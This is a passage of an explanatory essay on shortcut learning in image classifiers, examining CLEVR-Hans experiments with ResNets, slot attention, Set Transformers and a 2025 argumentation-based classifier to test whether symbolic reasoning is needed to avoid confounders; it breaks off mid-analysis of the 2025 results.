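# Can small neural image classifiers learn the intended rule from confounded data, or do they need symbolic reasoning?

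## What the question is, and what a shortcut-free rule would be

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (weights, or parameters) start out random. Training means running labelled pictures through the network and, after each batch, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A trained network usually does well on new pictures of the same kind, but it can do surprisingly badly on pictures that differ in ways most people would consider irrelevant. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the network can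 label most of them correctly by detecting grass.

In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025) trained two fairly small neural networks on images with misleading correlations of this sort, and both did poorly. They concluded that some form of symbolic reasoning (explicit rules over named properties such as "large" or "cube") appears necessary to do better, unless the models are much larger.

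If that claim is right, a classifier that keeps working when the setting changes needs more structure: a component that finds objects, a vocabulary of properties, a program that reasons over them, and usually people to label the properties. If it is wrong, training the same small network differently, or on better-chosen pictures, might be enough. Even with the word "appears", the claim is strong because it is about necessity. The two failed networks show only that two training recipes led to the wrong rule. Ruling out small networks without symbols would take an argument that covers other recipes too, and a single plain network that learned the right rule from the same pictures would refute the claim.

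### Shortcuts and intended rules

A trained network implements a decision rule, a mapping from pictures to classes. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy task, telling stars from moons, to show that several rules can fit the same pictures. In training, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore sort the training pictures correctly: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels. A plain three-layer network learned position. It scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the researchers put the shapes elsewhere.

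Classifying by position is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on pictures produced in the same way as the training pictures but isn't the rule people had in mind, and fails when the two rules give different answers. Classifying by shape is the intended rule. Position is the confounder, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of what defines the class. Statisticians use "confounder" for a common cause that makes two things look connected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, suggests that machine learning researchers leave the word to statisticians, but most papers in the field have not done so.

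Definitions of a shortcut also vary. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three, which define a shortcut by its failure under changed conditions, its lack of a causal link to the label, or its fragility to tiny adversarial changes. An experiment can check the first of these most directly.

A shortcut-free rule gives the same answers when the confounder changes and the defining features do not. Experimenters usually test for one with two sets of pictures: a confounded split, in which the confounder still accompanies the class, and an unconfounded split, in which they have broken that link. High accuracy on the confounded split and low accuracy on the unconfounded one points to a shortcut. High accuracy on both is limited evidence of a shortcut-free rule, because it rules out reliance only on the confounder that the test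 varied. The pictures alone also don't determine which rule is intended, since someone who wanted to sort shapes by position would call the star-or-moon outline the confounder.

### Two rules that fit every picture

The best-known illustration is ColorMNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits described in *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021). Each digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour throughout the training set, but in the test set the colours are shuffled or inverted. A simple convolutional network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 23% on the test images. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network may have learned a little about shape, but it mostly relied on colour. For a zero that the network had mistaken for a nine, the researchers also used a method that highlights the pixels behind a prediction. The method highlighted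 the zero, which doesn't show whether the network used colour or shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

The result looks like a blunder, yet given the training set it is hard to say what the network got wrong. Write $x_i$ for the training pictures and $y_i$ for their labels, and let $f$ be the rule that goes by shape and $g$ the rule that goes by colour. Then

$$f(x_i) = g(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

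Training lowers the total error on these pairs, and both rules already have zero error. They disagree only on pictures outside the training set, such as a green 7 when every training 7 was red. This is called underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis and gives no reason to choose between them. Ten thousand more red sevens would not help, and neither would holding some pictures back for validation, because those sevens are red too. *Shortcuts*, a magazine essay in The Gradient by three of the researchers behind the stars and moons task, likewise argues that shape and location are both valid solutions to that task, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer the one that people would.

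D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem in working systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that score about equally well on new data of the same kind. Training runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights, could produce models that relied on different shortcuts.

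Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the formula for the error) and the optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights. The default bias is often unhelpful. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that networks up to the size of an 18-layer ResNet favour whichever feature dominates the training data, whether or not it predicts the label in other data.

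But a network's bias towards a shortcut can be changed without using symbolic reasoning. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut in the stars-and-moons task, because of its design. On a two-class version of the coloured digits, Li and colleagues found that the network learned colour before shape, and that smaller training batches reduced its reliance on colour.

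The most direct experiment of this kind is in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers joined a digit and a small photograph into one image so that either half was enough to predict the label. A network with the standard activation function (the nonlinear step between layers, here ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero) used only the digit, and its accuracy stayed at chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. When the researchers replaced ReLU with an activation function learned for the purpose, the same architecture relied more on the photograph. However, they had tuned this function on validation images where only the photograph was informative, which supplied information missing from the training images. The effect was also partial, and with long enough training the network drifted back to the digits. Still, changing one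 small part of a purely neural network changed which rule it learned.

Once the training set contains exceptions, the labels can distinguish a rule based on shape from one based on colour. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) includes a coloured-digit task in which every training label is correct but the colour matches the label in only 85% of the pictures. A colour rule therefore gets 85% of the training pictures right, while a shape rule can get 100%. A network trained in the ordinary way still scored 82.8% on test pictures where the colour matched the label only 15% of the time, and it scored 91.2% on grey digits. The gap between the two scores shows that colour still had some influence, but the network was clearly using shape.

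Suppose, though, that someone also flips a quarter of the labels at random and lets the colours follow the flipped labels. Shape is then right 75% of the time and colour 85%, so the shortcut predicts the labels better than the intended rule does. The two-colour task as first published also has label noise. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) reports that a four-layer convolutional network trained on that task sorted the pictures internally into two clusters by colour and made almost no use of shape. This failure is little evidence of what the network would have learned if the labels did not favour colour.

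The 2025 claim is based on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-drawn scenes of solids in which both the intended rule and a shortcut fit the training data. In one class, every large cube in the training set is grey, although the class rule requires only a large cube and a large cylinder. A program that searches for logical rules has the same problem, because "a large cube and a large cylinder" and "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" both fit all the training pictures of that class, and expressing the rules in symbols doesn't determine which one to choose.

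### From pixels to a class

The standard small classifier in these experiments is the ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). The network receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter, usually a 3×3 block of weights, slides across the grid and computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it at each position. This operation, called convolution, produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer runs its own filters over the resulting maps, so later filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. At the end, the network averages each map, which leaves one number per pattern. It then uses a last set of weights to turn these numbers into a score for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities.

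What He and colleagues added was a bypass. If $x$ is what enters a block of two or three layers and $F(x)$ is what those layers compute, the block puts out

$$y = F(x) + x,$$

so the layers only have to learn a correction to what came in. Without the bypass, a 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one even on its own training pictures. With it, greater depth helped, and the published versions run from 18 to 152 layers. He and colleagues call the bypasses "shortcut connections", an unlucky coincidence. The other common name, skip connections, avoids the confusion.

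A ResNet has no place set aside for an object. Whatever it registers about a grey cube ends up in the same list of numbers as everything else in the scene. Slot attention, from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, is an attempt to divide that information up. It starts from the output of a convolutional network before any averaging: $N$ feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each patch of the picture, with the patch's position mixed in. It also has $K$ slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$, which are vectors with random starting values. The module first computes how well each feature matches each slot,

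$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}},$$

where $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps that bring features and slots to a common length $D$. It then turns the matches into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

The sum at the bottom runs over the slots, and that detail does most of the work. For any one feature the weights add up to one across the slots, so the slots compete for it. With two slots and match scores of 2 and 0, the better match gets 88% of the feature and the other slot gets 12%. Each slot then takes a weighted average of what it has won,

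$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} A_{lj}}\, v(x_i),$$

with $v$ a third learned map, and a small recurrent unit blends $u_j$ into the slot's old value. The whole round then repeats, three times in the original experiments. A slot that happened to start slightly nearer the cube's features gets more of them, moves towards them, and matches them better still in the next round.

This procedure does not define what an object is. The hope is that training will lead each slot to represent one object. Locatello and colleagues trained the module either by having a network rebuild the picture from the slots or by using labels for the objects' properties. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that existing versions are too sensitive to low-level features and handle contours and shapes poorly.

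Because the start is random, a cube may land in slot 2 for one picture and slot 7 for the next. Ten slots have 10! possible orders, over 3.6 million, and all of them describe the same scene. An ordinary multilayer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that reads the slots laid end to end has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about a cube in slot 2 does not carry over to slot 7. It would have to learn the same rule separately for different positions.

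The *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) avoids this. It updates each vector with an attention-weighted sum over all the vectors, using the same learned weights at every position, so reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs. It then uses a learned query vector to compute a weighted sum over the whole set, which is the same in any order. This helps with a rule like "contains a large cube and a large cylinder", which doesn't depend on order. It does nothing about colour, though, so a Set Transformer can learn "grey" as easily as "large".

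### Where the neural part ends

People who disagree about whether such systems need symbols often mean different things by "symbolic". Some mean the representation, since the first part of the system may output a list of unnamed numbers or something closer to "object 3: large, grey, metal, cube". Others mean the decision step, which may be another stack of weighted sums or a set of written rules. Supervision is strictly a separate issue, though it tends to vary with the use of symbols. Training may use class labels alone, or it may add concept supervision, meaning labels for each object's shape, colour and so on.

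The literature's use of "neuro-symbolic" does not follow these distinctions. Stammer and colleagues apply the term to their combination of slot attention and Set Transformer because it passes through a table of named properties. Its decision step is a neural network with no logical rule in it. The system still took shortcuts, even though its slot module had already learned from property labels on CLEVR, the older image set on which CLEVR-Hans builds. De Olim Gaul and colleagues also count that system as neurosymbolic, but they count slot attention followed by an MLP as purely neural. A Set Transformer and an MLP treat order differently, but neither does any logic.

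Their ResNet is a plain classifier trained on class labels, while the slot module in their symbolic system was trained on labels for the objects' properties. Comparing the two changes the representation, the decision step and the supervision at once, so a gap in accuracy could come from any of them.

### Which kind of scale

The escape clause in the 2025 claim, "without large model scaling", is loose in a similar way. Read literally it means more parameters, and on their own those are a doubtful remedy. Teney and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, hold that widening a network changes how much it can fit and leaves its inductive bias alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* goes further and calls oversized models more prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the few exceptions in the training set and go on using the confounder for the rest. (That worry lapses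 when the training set has no exceptions, as with the grey cubes.)

Scale can also mean more data for the task, but the effect depends on which pictures are added. If the intended rule and the shortcut fit the training data equally well, more pictures drawn in the same way will not separate them, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear as datasets grow. Even a few pictures that break the link between confounder and class provide evidence for one rule over the other.

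A network can also be pretrained, meaning trained on other pictures beforehand. He and colleagues trained their ResNets on ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes, and later users often start from such weights instead of random ones. Pretraining gives a network a different inductive bias for a scene of coloured solids without adding any parameters. Slot attention has also been combined with pretraining. *QASA* (2026) describes a successor called DINOSAUR that reconstructs the features of a pretrained network instead of the raw pixels, to cope better with real images. A small pretrained network and a huge one trained from random weights are both "scaled up" in some sense, but success with one would be very little evidence about the other.

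## The first CLEVR-Hans experiment: a ResNet and an object-based network on confounded scenes

Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans because the confounders in most earlier image sets were too easy to remove. In Decoy-MNIST, for instance, a small patch in one corner reveals the digit. The patch doesn't touch the digit, so anyone who notices it can cover it up. In CLEVR-Hans, the misleading feature is a property of the objects that define the class.

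The scenes come from the generator behind CLEVR, a dataset for testing visual reasoning. "Hans" refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it. Most scenes contain three to ten solids, each a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, rubber or metal, in one of eight colours. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. The training and validation images have the same confounders, and only the test images are unconfounded.

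CLEVR-Hans3, the smaller version, has three classes:

| Class | Intended rule | Confounder in training and validation | In the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the large cube has a random colour |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none | no change |

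Other solids fill the rest of each scene, and they may satisfy part of another class's rule. For example, a class 2 picture can contain a large grey cube as long as it has no large cylinder.

CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these three classes and adds four whose rules involve position and number. *CLEVR Hans*, the web page for the images by Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, gives the new rules. One class has a small cyan object in front of two red ones, and in training the cyan object is always a cube. Another has at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one. The third has three spheres in the left half of the picture, and a tenth of its images also have three metal cylinders in the right half. The last has only the three metal cylinders on the right. The 2021 paper describes four of the seven classes as confounded, but the rules include a change between training and test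 for only three, the ones with the grey cube, the metal sphere and the cyan cube.

### Why covering pixels cannot remove a colour

Researchers had already found ways of correcting a network through its explanations. A program computes a heat map of the pixels that influenced a prediction, a person marks the pixels that should not have mattered, and training resumes with a penalty for relying on them. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write out the best-known penalty, "right for the right reasons". Without a further term that keeps the weights small, it is

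$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification error, and the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The mask $m$ is 1 for pixels the person has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the gradient pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

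*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) instead adds counterexamples, which are extra training pictures that weaken the confounder. On pictures of clothes with a corner patch that indicated the class, even the smallest number of counterexamples raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) calls this exchange between a person and a network explanatory interactive learning, and presents it as a way to "un-Hans" machines. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six such methods. The methods raised test accuracy on Decoy-MNIST from 78.9% to between 96.6% and 99.1%, but none improved accuracy on photographs of skin lesions.

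This approach fails on the grey cube because the same pixels show its colour, shape and size. Masking the cube removes the evidence the network needs for the intended rule, while leaving it unmasked keeps the colour visible. Converting all the pictures to greyscale would remove the colour cue, but it would also remove the blue and yellow that define class 3.

*Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023) replaces the person with a second network, the critic, which gives feedback on the first network's explanations. With corner patches, the feedback raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 63.5% to 79.0%. With coloured digits, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 59.3% to 57.6%. When the training data also included digits without the confounder, training with the feedback did much worse than ordinary training, reaching 46.0% instead of 87.2%. The heat maps were as ambiguous here as they were for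 the zero mistaken for a nine.

A network with better heat maps hasn't necessarily learned a better rule, either. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on pictures of clothes with three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background correlated with the class, and a colour cast over the whole picture. Training objectives that pushed the heat map onto the object increased the share of heat there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the object raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. It helped most against squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and much less against the colour cast, which covers the object too.

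Part of the trouble is that an imperceptible change to the irrelevant pixels can drastically alter the gradients, as Ghitu and colleagues point out. Their improved penalty acts on the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each picture, and it raised accuracy by about 6 points on average over earlier methods. However, the person's mask still only marks locations, so it cannot single out the colour of the cube.

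### The two networks and their scores

The ResNet in the 2021 experiment was a 34-layer model without its last six convolutional layers. Stammer and colleagues removed them because the full network's heat maps were too coarse for images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. They trained the shortened network on class labels alone, for 100 passes through the data.

In the object-based network, a slot attention module with ten slots, pretrained on CLEVR's property labels, turns the picture into a table with one row per object, giving its shape, size, material, colour and position. For shape, size and colour, the program keeps only the most likely value, so an object's colour is recorded as "grey" or "red", with no intermediate values. A small Set Transformer then uses the table to choose the class. It learned this from the class labels of the CLEVR-Hans pictures, in 50 passes over the training data.

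The scores below are balanced accuracies, which weight every class equally, in per cent and averaged over five random starts. For each start, the researchers kept the version with the lowest error on the validation images. Those images are confounded too, so this choice could not favour the intended rule.

| Network | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 validation | CLEVR-Hans7 test |
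|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.55 | 70.34 | 96.09 | 84.50 |
| ResNet, feedback on heat maps | 99.69 | 70.77 | 96.08 | 89.26 |
| Object-based network | 98.55 | 81.71 | 96.88 | 90.97 |
| Object-based network, feedback on properties | 100.00 | 91.31 | 98.76 | 94.96 |

Every row shows a drop from validation to test, as do the baselines that de Olim Gaul and colleagues trained later. An overall score of 70% might suggest that the ResNet had half learned the task, but the breakdown by class gives a different picture. It classified 97% of class 2 and all of class 3 correctly, and only 12% of class 1. With eight colours, about one large cube in eight should still be grey in the test images, if the generator picks the colours equally often. A classifier that required a grey cube for class 1 and made no other mistakes would therefore score

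$$\frac{12.5 + 100 + 100}{3} \approx 70.8\%,$$

and the ResNet scored 70.3%. Almost its entire shortfall comes from one colour in one class.

The metal sphere hardly reduced the ResNet's accuracy on class 2. If half the small spheres in the test images are rubber, a classifier that required metal would miss about half of class 2, and the ResNet missed 3%. Stammer and colleagues note the contrast without explaining it, but the errors on class 1 suggest a possible reason. The ResNet assigned 71% of the class 1 pictures to class 2, although they do not satisfy the rule for class 2. It may have been using class 2 as a default for any picture that had neither a grey cube with a cylinder nor the blue and yellow spheres. Changing a sphere from metal to rubber would not affect that default. In that case, the 97% accuracy on class 2 is only weak evidence that the ResNet had learned the rule, or that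 networks are more likely to use colour as a shortcut than material.

The object-based network also took the shortcut, though less completely. Its accuracy on class 1 averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points between runs, and explanations of individual predictions confirmed that it was using the colour. Stammer and colleagues think it beat the ResNet because the table makes features such as material easier to pick up. The results by class don't fit that explanation very well, because the gain came from class 1, where colour is the confounder. On class 2, the ResNet already reached 97%, and the object-based network reached 92% in the run the paper shows. A more likely explanation is that the table represents "grey", "large" and "cube" equally, with one entry each, whereas in raw pixels a colour is probably easier to detect than a shape.

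The exact size of the advantage is uncertain. When *Learning by Self-Explaining* repeated the experiment with the same kind of object-based network, the network reached 86.0% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images, four points more than in 2021.

### Feedback on properties

With a table of properties, a person can object to the colour of the cube and leave its shape alone. To do this, the researchers needed to know how much each entry of the table contributed to a decision. They used a method called integrated gradients. If $z$ is the table written as a list of numbers and $g$ is the score for a class, the contribution of entry $j$ is

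$$e_j = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input grows from an empty table to the real one, and the integral adds up how sensitive the score is to entry $j$ along the way. The feedback is a second list, $A$, with a 1 for every entry that should matter and a 0 for the rest. Training adds the squared differences $(A_j - e_j)^2$ to the ordinary error.

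The ones and zeros come from the class rules. Stammer and colleagues give this example for class 1:

$$\forall\,\text{img}:\ \text{isclass}(\text{img}, 1) \Rightarrow \exists\,\text{obj}\,[\text{in}(\text{obj}, \text{img}) \wedge \text{size}(\text{obj}, \text{large}) \wedge \text{shape}(\text{obj}, \text{cube})].$$

The formula means that every class 1 picture contains a large cube. It determines which entries get a 1, and logic is not used after that. The decision step is the same Set Transformer with different weights.

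This feedback raised test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 from 81.71% to 91.31%. The researchers simulated the person giving the feedback and assumed that this person knew the correct rules completely. The result shows that a neural decision step can learn something close to the intended rule when the training signal favours it, but not what a network would learn from confounded pictures alone, because the true rules came from outside the network. When the researchers gave the Set Transformer a table of the objects' true properties instead of the slot module's output, the same feedback took it to near-perfect accuracy, so many of the remaining errors were errors of perception. Some of the gain may come from the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), which was ten times higher in the runs with feedback. The paper reports no run with the higher rate alone.

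In another run, the researchers used more modest feedback, which would be easier to get from a real person. They supplied a single correction for all classes, that grey should never matter, and penalised the gradients of the grey entries. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so the average for classes 2 and 3 must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Stammer and colleagues call the overall benefit minor and don't discuss this drop. Correctly naming the confounder removed most of the errors on class 1, but it didn't produce a classifier with the right rules for all three classes.

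*Learning by Self-Explaining* tested a way to train the object-based network without the outside knowledge. The network generates several logical explanations for its decisions, a critic ranks them by how useful they are for classifying pictures, and the network then trains towards the best one. Using only confounded pictures, this method raised test accuracy from 86.0% to 90.9%, about as much as adding some unconfounded pictures to ordinary training (91.2%). The standard deviations were above 4 points with only five runs each, so the gain is suggestive at best. If the gain is real, changing the training method moved the network towards the intended rule without new information about that rule.

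The ResNet's feedback consisted only of outlines of the relevant objects, and the added error term was lower when its heat maps matched them. On CLEVR-Hans3 its heat maps improved visibly, but its accuracy on class 1 stayed at 12%. The outlines showed where the cube and the cylinder were, whereas the object-based network's feedback specified which of their properties mattered for the classification. The gap between 70.77% and 91.31% therefore reflects differences in the information the researchers provided as well as in architecture.

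The feedback method may also have mattered. Friedrich and colleagues warn that rewarding a network for using the right region does not guarantee that it ignores the confounder. In their tests on images of clothes with corner patches, the same reward method left accuracy at 58%, while penalising gradients on the patch raised it to 89%.

### Seven classes instead of three

The outlines were more useful on CLEVR-Hans7, where they raised the ResNet's test accuracy from 84.50% to 89.26%, within two points of the object-based network without feedback. The ResNet's accuracy on class 1 rose from 43% to 73%. This suggests that feedback about regions can help even when the confounder is a colour. A mask cannot express "ignore grey", but it can still change what a network learns, perhaps by making it rely more on the cylinder.

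Even without feedback, the ResNet was much more accurate on class 1 with seven classes (43%) than with three (12%). Stammer and colleagues write that all their models improved on the classes that the two versions share, but their breakdown supports this only for class 1. On class 2 the ResNet fell from 97% to 88%, as one would expect if it had been using that class as a default, because elimination is harder with seven options. None of the networks improved on the class with the blue and yellow spheres, where they were already at 99% or 100%.

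They attribute the improvement to the larger set having many more pictures in which a large grey cube appears without the large cylinder and the label is not class 1. Grey is then a less reliable sign of class 1, and the network relies on it less. This is plausible, but the large cube in a class 1 training picture is still always grey, so "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" fits all 21,000 training images as well as the intended rule does. The extra pictures count against a cruder shortcut, one that looks for a grey cube and ignores the cylinder. CLEVR-Hans7 also has more than twice as many training images and requires the network to use number and position, and the experiment does not separate these influences. Whatever the cause, the same small ResNet, trained in the same way on class labels alone, recognised over three times as many class 1 pictures.

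Counting remained difficult for the object-based network. After feedback, the errors in its explanations, measured against the true rules, shrank by 62% to 73% for most classes. They shrank by only 29% for the class with two red objects and the class with three spheres, which both require counting. The researchers suspect a weakness in the Set Transformer as the cause.

### The same rules without the confounders

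The 2021 paper does not report how well its ResNet would have done if the large cubes in the training images had come in all colours. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on versions of the two image sets without confounders, and it reached 97.87% accuracy on the three-class set and 98.71% on the seven-class set. A small convolutional network can therefore learn to sort these scenes from class labels alone, with no table of objects and no enlargement. The confounded training images did not favour the intended rule over the confounded one.

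Turan and colleagues also measured how much a few unconfounded pictures help networks that classify from a list of discovered concepts. In their own system, one network selects a dozen concepts and another decides the class from those alone. Its test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 was 94.2% with no unconfounded training pictures, 97.1% with 105 (1% of the training set), and 98.9% with 525. An ordinary nonlinear classifier using the same concepts needed more unconfounded pictures for a similar improvement. Its accuracy was 95.0% with none, 96.1% with 525, and 98.1% with 2,100.

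The 95.0% is notable because it is 13 points above the object-based network of 2021, and because the module that supplied the concepts had learned them on ordinary CLEVR scenes, largely without property labels. Comparisons across papers are rough, but two networks that both work from objects can evidently differ greatly in how much they rely on the cube being grey. The series with added clean pictures did not include a ResNet, so it is unknown how many differently coloured cubes a plain network would need.

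## The 2025 experiment behind the claim that symbolic reasoning is needed

The claim comes from a workshop paper by De Olim Gaul and colleagues at Imperial College London, whose main aim was to build an image classifier whose decisions people could follow. In their classifier, a formal debate between stored examples picks the class. They included the ResNet and the plain slot attention network for comparison. When both did badly on CLEVR-Hans, the researchers wrote that purely neural approaches "cannot perform well" on it, and that a form of symbolic reasoning "appears necessary to achieve higher performance on this task without large model scaling".

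### How stored pictures decide the class

Their system is SAA-CBR, short for Slot Attention Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning. Case-based reasoning means classifying something new by comparing it with past examples. The system has a neural part and a symbolic part, which the researchers train separately.

In the neural half, slot attention divides the picture among slots, and small networks predict the properties of the object in each slot. Training minimises

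$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \min_{\tau} \sum_{j} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_j, \hat{y}_{\tau(j)}\big).$$

The first term compares the picture $x$ with a copy $\hat{x}$ rebuilt from the slots. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, compares the true properties $y_j$ with the predicted ones using binary cross-entropy (BCE), a standard error measure for yes-or-no labels. Since the slots have no fixed order, the program looks for the matching $\tau$ between slots and objects that minimizes this error. This training stage uses property labels but no class labels.

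The program then turns the list of objects into a case, which is a set of features with a class label. Single properties work poorly as features. In class 2, for instance, the cube's material matters but the sphere's doesn't, so the program can't apply one choice to keep or drop "metal" to all objects. De Olim Gaul and colleagues therefore combine properties into larger features, such as "small metal cube" and "small sphere", and keep the useful ones. A small rubber sphere and a small metal sphere then both count as "small sphere".

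The decision itself uses abstract argumentation, a formalism in which one argument can "attack" another, meaning that it counts against it. Write a stored case as $(x, y)$, with features $x$ and class $y$. In the simplest version, case $a$ attacks case $b$ if

$$y_a \neq y_b \quad \text{and} \quad x_a \supsetneq x_b,$$

provided no other case with the label $y_a$ has a feature set strictly between the two. A more specific example thus serves as an exception to a more general one. There is also a default case with no features, which stands for the class the program assumes when nothing speaks against it. The new picture, $N$, attacks every stored case that has a feature $N$ lacks, because that case is irrelevant to it.

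The program first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until nothing changes. If it has accepted the default case, it assigns the picture the default class. Otherwise, it assigns the other class.

De Olim Gaul and colleagues illustrate this with a default case, $C_0$, which assigns class 1 (a large cube and a large cylinder), and four stored cases. $C_1$ has a large cylinder and belongs to another class. $C_3$ has a large cylinder and a large cube and belongs to class 1. $C_2$, from the other class, and $C_4$ both include a small sphere. The new picture contains a large cylinder, a large cube and a further cube. It has no small sphere, which rules out $C_2$ and $C_4$. Only a case with a small sphere could have attacked $C_3$, so $C_3$ survives and defeats $C_1$. Nothing is left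 to attack $C_0$, so the picture gets class 1. The resulting explanation is quite readable: a large cylinder alone would suggest another class, but this picture also has a large cube.

However, the same logic can give the wrong answer if the feature in $C_3$ is "large grey cube" instead. That feature fits the training pictures of class 1 just as well, and nothing in the procedure rules it out. Suppose the new picture has a large red cube. $N$ then lacks a feature of $C_3$ and attacks it. This leaves no accepted argument against $C_1$, so $C_1$ defeats the default and the picture gets the wrong class.

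Each debate can separate only two classes, so the researchers chained several together. For CLEVR-Hans3, one debate separates class 3 from the rest and another separates class 1 from class 2. In the worst case, computing time grows with the cube of the number of cases, which made using all 9,000 training pictures infeasible. The researchers instead clustered the pictures and stored the cluster centres, 900 for one debate and 500 for the other. For some debates, they also discarded centres with uncertain objects or let cases with the same label support one another.

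### Five models on two datasets

De Olim Gaul and colleagues compared SAA-CBR with four other models. The first was an 18-layer ResNet, and the second was slot attention followed by a three-layer MLP. The third was OC-NAL (Object-Centric Neuro-Argumentative Learning), an earlier system on which they modelled their own. It learns logical rules with exceptions from labelled examples, but its learning algorithm could handle only ten examples per class. The fourth was the object-based network of 2021, which combines slot attention with a Set Transformer and which they call NS-CL (Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner).

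They used CLEVR-Hans3 unchanged but dropped one class from CLEVR-Hans7, which has a small cyan object in front of two red ones, because relative positions would have required too many combined features. With classes of equal size, random guessing would score 33.3% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 16.7% on the six remaining classes of CLEVR-Hans7. The scores are percentages averaged over five runs. As before, only the test images are unconfounded.

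| Model | Decision step | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 (six classes) validation | CLEVR-Hans7 (six classes) test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | neural | 59.02 | 48.71 | 30.96 | 29.44 |
| Slot attention with MLP | neural | 55.00 | 52.97 | 62.90 | 58.33 |
| OC-NAL | argumentation | 66.87 | 68.76 | 15.57 | 15.75 |
| SAA-CBR | argumentation | 75.59 | 75.13 | 62.16 | 62.87 |
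| NS-CL | Set Transformer | 98.86 | 82.43 | 96.00 | 91.29 |

The ranking on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images fits the claim, since the three models that the researchers count as using symbols take the top three places. The results on the larger dataset support it less. OC-NAL scores no better than guessing there, which the researchers attribute to the limit of ten examples per class. Symbolic reasoning was therefore clearly not sufficient for a good score on this dataset, though it could still be necessary. SAA-CBR leads the slot attention network with the MLP by less than five points, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points between SAA-CBR's own runs, and that network is slightly ahead on the validation images.

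### A ResNet that had not learned the shortcut either

The most informative result in the table is the ResNet's 59.02% on the CLEVR-Hans3 validation images. Those images are still confounded, so a network that had learned either the shortcut or the intended rule should score close to 100%, as the 2021 ResNet did with 99.55%.

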